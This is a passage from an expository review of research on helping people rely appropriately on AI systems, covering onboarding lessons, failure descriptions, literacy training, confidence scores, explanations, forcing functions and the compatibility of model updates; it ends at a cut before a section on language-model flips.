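Half the participants couldn't put the lesson into words, so the researchers next had a program write the descriptions. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called IntegrAI, which looks for groups of similar cases where people should change how they use the AI.

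The algorithm needs a set of cases with known answers. For each case, it also needs data on whether the AI is right, whether people are right without the AI, and whether people who have the AI tend to use its answer. An embedding model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists.

The invented example below arranges eight road images in a line, with similar images next to each other. The last two columns show how many correct answers people would gain or lose by following an instruction instead of their current habit.

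| Image | Person alone | AI | Present habit | Gain if told to use the AI | Gain if told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Ignore AI | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Ignore AI | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Ignore AI | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Ignore AI | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Ignore AI | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | Right | Right | Use AI | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Use AI | 0 | +1 |
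| 8 | Right | Wrong | Use AI | 0 | +1 |

At present, people get only images 3, 5 and 6 right. The algorithm starts with a trial region and adjusts its centre and radius to raise the total gain. For the instruction to use the AI, the best region covers images 1 to 4 and adds three right answers. Extending it to image 5 would reduce the gain to two. For the instruction to ignore the AI, the best region covers images 7 and 8 and adds two right answers. The algorithm therefore keeps the first region.

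It then recalculates the gains as if people had already learned that lesson, and searches again. This time the best region is images 7 and 8, with the instruction to ignore the AI. After that, no further lesson would improve the results, so the search ends. People who follow both lessons and otherwise keep to their habits get all eight images right.

With real data, each image is represented by hundreds of numbers instead of one position in a line, and the algorithm can give some more weight than others. It also limits how large, small or mixed a region can be, and drops any region that gains too little.

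A language model then describes each region. It receives short captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them. The program adds the outside case that fits this description best and the inside case that fits it worst to the examples, and the model writes a new description. In one illustration, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the model's description included the empty road.

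The lessons work much as before, except that learners no longer have to write the rule. After answering and seeing who was right, they read the description, the recommendation, and the accuracy of people and the AI in that region. They can also browse other cases from the region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. Everyone who used an AI first saw a card with general information about it, including its average accuracy.

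| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, recommendations during use | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic-light task, people who had taken the lessons were right 5.4 percentage points more often than those who had only seen the card, and they took about 6 seconds per image instead of 8. It is less clear that the algorithm's regions and descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different region-finding method, without descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The difference between their score and the 82.6% scored by people who took the lessons could be due to chance.

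### Why the lessons brought no gain on MMLU

On the MMLU questions, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone. Each answer also came with a one-sentence explanation, which sometimes indicated that the model couldn't determine the answer, so people already had some warning.

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the test was at fault. A user may learn that the AI is probably wrong about a statistics question but still be unable to answer it, so the final answer is no better. They reused that experiment's questions and lessons, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. They also added questions that matched none of the taught patterns.

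After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting the AI's failures. The average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations), and people without graduate training in computer science gained the most. But the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and they saw the same questions before and after the lessons. The study had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

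The lessons also did harm in some subjects. The table shows how often people were right about whether the AI would fail.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy fell in anatomy too. The lessons named most of the subjects where accuracy rose. In the subjects where it fell, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't really fit. Transfer is therefore a problem even within a single test, because someone can remember a lesson perfectly and still apply it to the wrong questions.

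Another objection to onboarding is that the teacher must already know where the AI fails. IntegrAI is meant to find this out automatically, but Stringham and colleagues found that it often didn't. They took known patterns of failure, such as particular kinds of school maths problem, and rated how closely automatically written descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI's descriptions averaged between 2.4 and 3.25, depending on the model and the set of questions. A rating of 3 often meant the description left out something important.

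Giving GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asking what they had in common was simpler and did better, averaging between 2.9 and 4.5. But neither method can find a kind of failure that is missing from the test cases, and both require someone to know the right answers to those cases.

The teaching program also needs data on how often learners are right on each topic, because the AI's errors matter less where people would make the same ones. In simulations for the 2021 study, 30 lessons brought learners to within about 6 points of the best possible accuracy when the program had this data, and within about 13 points when it didn't. The gap was 17 points for learners who had no lessons.

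### Descriptions for groups of cases

Developers often know some of their system's weaknesses from testing. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose passing this knowledge on to users in short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They showed each statement during use, beside the cases it applied to, but a developer could also teach the statements in advance.

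In three experiments with 225 people in total, participants detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. They worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of where it fails. The AI was a mock-up with a fixed pattern of errors. Each participant saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 from two weak groups, such as reviews with many exclamation marks or two similar kinds of woodpecker. Its accuracy was therefore 73%, although participants were told it was 90%.

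On reviews and birds, people with the AI and descriptions did better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people with the AI and no descriptions. On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a clear difference.

The descriptions worked best for the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart until the AI misled them, and a warning brought their accuracy back up. With the reviews, the descriptions made no clear difference to accuracy in the groups where the AI was weak. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who read that the AI was 20% accurate could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Participants seem not to have done this consistently. In the review and bird experiments, people with descriptions improved over the 30 cases, so they may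 have needed practice to use the warnings well.

Cabrera and colleagues report that people relied on the AI more for cases without a warning. On ordinary reviews, the AI raised accuracy by about 14 points without descriptions and 21 points with them. With only about 25 people in each group, the difference between those gains could be due to chance, but there is no sign that warning people about some cases made them distrust the AI's good advice on others.

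### General warnings and AI literacy training

Warnings that don't say where an AI fails are more likely to lower users' reliance on all its answers than on just the wrong ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They followed the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students reject more of the right suggestions. It told them that ChatGPT could be wrong but gave them little help in working out which puzzles it had got wrong.

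Asking people to be sceptical may not help. According to TRR 318, a German research programme, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tried this with people who classified images using AI advice that got worse over time. Asking for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

A warning that says which uses are risky can discourage those uses more than safer ones. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. These adults were less willing to ask higher-risk questions than people who saw neither, but about as willing to ask lower-risk ones. The study measured intentions rather than actual use, and the lesson covered when a mistake would be dangerous, not when one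 was likely.

Some training mainly changes how much people feel they know about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model going through its training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group (55.2 points versus 51.4). Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, so the role-play probably didn't cause the drop.

A classroom study gives a better idea of how training affects people's judgement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they and pupils who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested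 prompt, but half the prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce poor answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good suggested prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Used a poor suggested prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They became warier of poor prompts but not clearly warier of good ones. However, their sensitivity to the difference between the two kinds of prompt (*d*′) was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for pupils who had not attended, and this gap could be due to chance.

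This training seemed to transfer, unlike lessons about particular failures, since the workshop used no science problems. The teacher also didn't need to know in advance which questions the chatbot would get wrong. The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not predict how they behaved or how well they did.

The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, because the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The remaining 116 may have differed in science ability, and nobody tested them again after those two days.

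### Practising with a weaker model

Students may learn sooner to check an AI's answers if it makes mistakes they can see. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* describes a university course on data visualisation in which students used a small version of Qwen 2.5 that runs on an ordinary laptop. The model was useful for short exchanges but made more errors than the large commercial models.

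The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three groups. The first group had to attempt each task before consulting the model. The second could consult it at any time but had to check its output against course materials and justify what they used. The third could use it as they liked. The 42 students who completed all three surveys rated the model's credibility at the start, middle and end of the course.

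By the end, the average credibility rating was 5.65 among students who attempted the task first, 6.22 among those who had to check the output, and 6.60 among those with no restrictions, after adjustment for their ratings at the start. Only the difference between the attempt-first and unrestricted groups was statistically significant. Ratings in the unrestricted group had risen by the middle of the course, so using a model that often made mistakes was not enough to make students more sceptical. Since every group used the same model, the study can't show whether using a weak model makes students more sceptical than using a strong one.

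The study also didn't test whether students caught more errors. Several did say they had begun to double-check the model's answers, though, and one who had to verify its output reported going through it "with a fine comb".

Another student reasoned that if small models hallucinate this much, bigger ones must be even worse. Larger models often make fewer such errors, so the student had drawn the wrong lesson about the systems he or she was most likely to use after the course. Lessons about one system can also go out of date when its provider replaces the model.

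## Whether confidence scores, hedged wording and explanations help

Lessons about an AI system can go out of date when its provider replaces the model, but a cue that comes with each answer, such as a confidence score, a phrase like "I'm not sure", or an explanation, can change along with the model. Some designs also make users stop and think before they accept an answer. Any of these could improve the decision at hand without teaching users where the system fails, which would leave them no better off once it is removed.

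### Confidence scores

Suppose a model attaches an accurate confidence score to every answer, so that 95% of the answers marked 95% are right. If a right answer again earns 4 cents and a wrong one costs 16, the user only has to accept every answer marked above 80%. A mental model of the error boundary would add little, because the score already gives the chance that the answer is right.

To help users, a confidence score must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. Lena's estimate of 80% was calibrated, but it was the same for every answer, so it couldn't show which ones were wrong.

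An overconfident score can be worse than none. If answers marked 95% are right only 70% of the time, a user who trusts the score accepts them all. With 4 cents gained for each right answer and 16 cents lost for each wrong one, that user loses an average of 2 cents per answer (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 16 = −2). People can learn to correct a distorted score, as they did in the dot experiment, but they had feedback after every answer.

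In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Its confidence scores for the reviews were poorly calibrated, so the researchers adjusted them before showing them to participants. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time. No group saw the answer without the score, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the score.

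Language models' confidence scores often deserve less trust. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures of calibration, which come from classification tasks, miss many of the ways these models fail. This is a particular problem for agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, check their results or ask for help.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and some the answer with each word shaded by how unlikely it was according to the model.

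| Uncertainty shown for | Final answers correct | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each step | 64.6% | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people about 6 points more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The diagram of steps led people to check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and also searched the web less.

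Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the scores that common methods produce, without selecting good ones, so their experiment is evidence about typical displays, not about what an accurate score could do. Earlier tests of word-level cues found the opposite effect on agreement. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), such cues reduced overreliance, but they often slowed users down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

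Explaining why a model is uncertain may add little once people know how uncertain it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Their average confidence was almost the same whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty (5.78 on a seven-point scale), an explanation of its verdict (5.70) or no explanation (5.78).

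### What the model knows and what its wording conveys

Most chatbot users see no confidence score and have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's explanations convey its confidence to readers. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence to be the probability it gave its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". People then read the model's explanation of its answer, without these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

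The table gives calibration error, where lower is better, and discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
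| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The models' own confidence was a fair guide to which answers were doubtful, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at identifying those answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Newer systems outperform all three models, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

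In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of three lengths. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical bare statement had 9.

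In the "matched wording" rows, the wording fitted the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Matching closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in discrimination.

This result is partly a simulation. Participants saw hedges that were unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which somewhat overstates the benefit of matching. But the average discrimination for GPT-3.5 across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. No participant used a model whose hedges always matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

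Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately when the model's wording matched its confidence. They could recognise a doubtful answer but rarely knew a better one. Across these experiments, when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time. However, they had to choose an answer. Recognising a doubtful answer is more useful in work where a person can leave a question open or ask an expert.

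The wording of a hedge may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation could help a user judge an answer, because bad reasoning might expose a wrong one. In the experiment with reviews and logic questions, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's judgement of a review, or gave a short argument for its answer to a logic question. Adding these explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve people's results. On beer reviews, people scored 88% with an explanation and 89% without one.

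The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answers tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and relied on it less.

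The researchers also tried arguing for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Having a person rather than the AI choose which phrases to highlight in the reviews didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory.

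Text explanations may be especially persuasive to beginners. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When given text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to the system's answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 73% of cases where it was wrong.

Many current models also show their reasoning, or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. High school graduates judged answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to very hard science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents. The last column gives discrimination as *d*′, calculated from the other two columns.

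| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, and the two groups had the same overall accuracy (60.4%). The full-reasoning group was readier to accept answers, which is a disadvantage if mistakes are serious. Even the summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only arguments on both sides really helped people tell the difference.

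Presenting arguments for both sides is promising, but this experiment, with 25 people in each group, is too small to show that it works better than showing the reasoning. The 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance.

People's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning helpful in 57%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements, compared with 36% accepted and 67% right when they didn't.

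### Explanations that make checking cheaper

One reply to these disappointing results is that most of the explanations took nearly as much effort to check as the task itself. Suppose, with the earlier payoffs, that an answer has an 80% chance of being right and a check always exposes an error. Accepting the answer unchecked earns nothing on average, while checking it earns 3.2 cents minus the value of the effort. An explanation that reduces that effort from 6 cents' worth to 4 shouldn't change what a sensible user does, but one that reduces it to 1 cent's worth should.

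If the answer has a 95% chance of being right, a check is worth only 0.8 cents. An overconfident score can therefore do further harm by persuading users to skip worthwhile checks.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

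The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, where finding the way unaided took the most work, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were no better than a suggestion alone, presumably because they took so much work to follow. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

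So people don't accept wrong answers just because they come with an explanation. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a wrong path always has a visible flaw. A language model can give a wrong medical answer with an explanation that contains no error a layperson could spot.

Links to sources can make an AI system's answers easier to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Their benefit depends on the quality of the sources and on whether people open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also increase trust in an answer they only weakly support.

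### Making users think first

A more forceful approach is to interrupt the user. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis they think of, and researchers call these methods cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace and a substitute for it. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions. One design made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

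| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. The prompts seem to have made people less willing to take the AI's advice in general, including some correct advice.

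People rated the prompted versions as more complex than the versions with only an explanation (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't find the task more difficult. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might well choose one that helps people less with the AI's errors. For the whole task, including the choice of replacement, the prompts clearly improved performance on those errors only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

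*Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing functions can make people defer to AI more, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. Permission requests from coding agents seem to have a similar problem, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

### After the cue disappears

A good confidence score could teach users where a model tends to fail, even without feedback, and they could retain this after the score is removed. Someone who keeps seeing low scores on questions about dates may conclude that the model is bad at dates and remember this later. But someone who only checks whether the score is above 80% need not notice which questions get low scores. Researchers could test this by removing the score, asking people to predict the model's errors, and comparing their predictions with those of people who never saw the score.

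The maze studies couldn't have taught people where to expect the AI's errors, because the researchers spread those errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern. The highlighted path did help people catch an error in front of them.

Explanations can teach people something about how a system works. *Transferable XAI* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in a study of 400 people. One group saw explanations designed to connect what they had learned about an AI in one task to a second task. In recall trials, this group was better at remembering which factors the AI used than people who had seen ordinary explanations or none. Remembering these factors should help them predict what the AI will say, but not necessarily when it will be wrong.

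An AI's confidence scores can also change how confident people are in their own decisions. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted other people's incomes, first alone, then with an AI that showed its confidence, then alone again, with 40 cases in each stage. Their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. This shift was weaker among people who learned after each decision whether it was correct. It can make people worse at judging when to trust themselves, because their confidence can change without any change in their skill.

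## How a more accurate update can make the user's decisions worse

A user learns about the errors of one version of an AI system. When the developer releases a more accurate version, the user's mental model stays the same and may now lead them to trust wrong answers.

Suppose a hospital's AI predicts which patients will need to return after discharge. Out of 1,000 patients, it is wrong about 50. The doctor who uses it has learned which kinds of patient these are, so she decides those cases herself and gets them all right. The developer then releases a version that is wrong about only 20 patients. The old version was right about all 20, so the doctor has no reason to doubt the new version's answers for them and accepts all 20 wrong answers.

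| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 20 |

The doctor also keeps working through the 50 old problem cases, although the new version gets them right.

The update would help a doctor who knew less about the old system's errors. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would go from 50 wrong decisions to 20. If doctors catch none of the new errors, the update harms only those who used to catch more than 30 of the old ones.

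### The compatibility score

To measure how far an update preserves the right answers users have come to rely on, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the compatibility score:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) × *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) / Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))

Here *h*₁ is the old version, *h*₂ is the new one and *x* is a case. *A* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is therefore the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old version was right for 950 patients and the new one is still right for 930 of them, so the score is 930/950, or about 0.98.

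That is the lowest score this update could have had, so it doesn't show that the update is safe. The new version makes only 20 errors, so it can fail on at most 20 of the 950 cases the old version got right. When both versions are accurate, the score is close to 1 whichever cases the new version gets wrong. Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right, though they write that it is 0 if all the errors are new.

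The score also doesn't depend on which answers the user checks. Suppose the doctor is more cautious and decides 200 cases herself, including the 50 that the old version got wrong. If the 20 new errors all fall among the other 150, she catches every one and makes no wrong decisions, but the score is still 0.98.

Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. Local compatibility is closer to what matters for the doctor, but a developer with thousands of users can hardly track what each of them trusts. The compatibility score instead counts every case the old version got right.

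### An update halfway through the game

To see how people cope with updates, Bansal and colleagues extended the assembly-line game to 150 rounds and replaced Marvin at round 75 with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For one group of players, the error boundary stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update: if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For a third group, the new boundary included objects that Marvin used to get right.

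Players first learned the original boundary, and their scores levelled off. The incompatible update then disrupted their play, and scores levelled off again as they learned the new boundary. Players with this update did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80% accuracy, while those with the compatible update did better.

The payoffs help explain why a more accurate update can make a player's decisions worse. A player who knows the boundary exactly earns an average of 3.2 cents a round with the old Marvin and 3.4 cents with the new one. Over 75 rounds, the improvement is worth 15 cents, less than the 16 cents a player loses by accepting one wrong answer.

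Suppose all of the new Marvin's errors are on objects it used to get right, and a player keeps using the old mental model. The player refuses 20% of the answers even though they are right, accepts 65% that are right and accepts 15% that are wrong. The player then earns an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round, 3 cents less than before the update. To make up the loss from each such round, the player needs 15 rounds of perfect play with the new Marvin.

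To come out ahead by round 150, this player would have to learn the new boundary within about five rounds. On average, the first new error doesn't appear until about the seventh. So the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit from an update this incompatible. The player would eventually come out ahead with the better Marvin, but after 45 rounds of relearning, that would take another 675 rounds.

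A player who doesn't notice a compatible update still earns 3.2 cents a round with the old mental model. The only drawback is that the player rejects some answers that are now right.

Players saw the result of every choice, so they had a good chance of noticing the change. Other users may not look for changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that people often kept trusting a system even when an update made it worse. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), Hatherley suggests that some users will defer to the latest version just because they assume it is better. He also points out that in medicine the relearning period is itself a safety risk.

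### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Bansal and colleagues chose how Marvin's errors would change, so the game can't show how often real updates are incompatible. To find out, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, as a developer might after collecting more data. They repeated this 500 times for each of three prediction tasks and two types of model. The table gives the average results. When the task is to predict which patients will die, for example, ranking accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

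| Prediction | Type of model | Ranking accuracy, old | Ranking accuracy, new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Failure to repay a loan | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
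| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

More data improved every model's ranking, but every update also made many previously correct answers wrong. In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

A score that low is hard to reconcile with a more accurate model. Suppose the old model was right on 70 cases out of 100. With a score of 0.40, the new one is right on only 28 of those 70. Even if it corrected all 30 of the old errors, it would be right on only 58 cases. The new mortality model ranked patients better, but if the old one was right more than about 63% of the time, the new one's yes-or-no answers must have been less accurate. The cutoff between "yes" and "no" may partly explain this.

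In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) avoid this problem with a measure based on how each version ranks patients by risk, which needs no cutoff. They also trained models that predict mortality to score well on this measure. Compared with existing ways of selecting an updated model, this training raised the measure by only 0.019, and the models remained about as good at telling high-risk from low-risk patients.

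### Penalising new errors

Models come out incompatible partly because ordinary training takes no account of the previous version. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

*L*c = *L* + *λ* × *D*

The first term, *L*, is the ordinary loss, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the new model gives the true answer. It is small when *q* is close to 1 and grows as *q* falls. The second term, *D*, called dissonance, equals *L* if the old model got the case right and 0 if it didn't. The developer sets *λ* to decide how much new errors matter.

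Suppose *λ* is 2 and the new model gives the true answer a probability of 20%, so *L* is 1.61. If the old model was wrong on this case, the total loss is 1.61. If the old model was right, it is 1.61 + 2 × 1.61 = 4.83. This is the same as giving three times the weight in training to each case the old model got right.

This explains why compatibility trades off against performance. As training gives more weight to cases that the old model already got right, the new model gains less from correcting the old errors. In all three domains, Bansal and colleagues found that they could at first raise the compatibility score with little loss of performance, but getting close to full compatibility reduced performance much more.

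They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only on cases the old model got right. Both did worse. Imitating the old model on every case copies its mistakes, and even where it was right, imitation copies the confidence of a weaker, less well-calibrated model.

Later methods also have trade-offs. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that have to learn new categories. On images from categories the classifier already knows, the method preserves the gap between the correct category's score and those of other categories, but this can leave the new categories poorly learned. Developers can also set a limit on new errors and improve the model as far as that allows. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adapts this approach to models that learn to decline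 questions they can't answer.

### Right-to-wrong flips in language models

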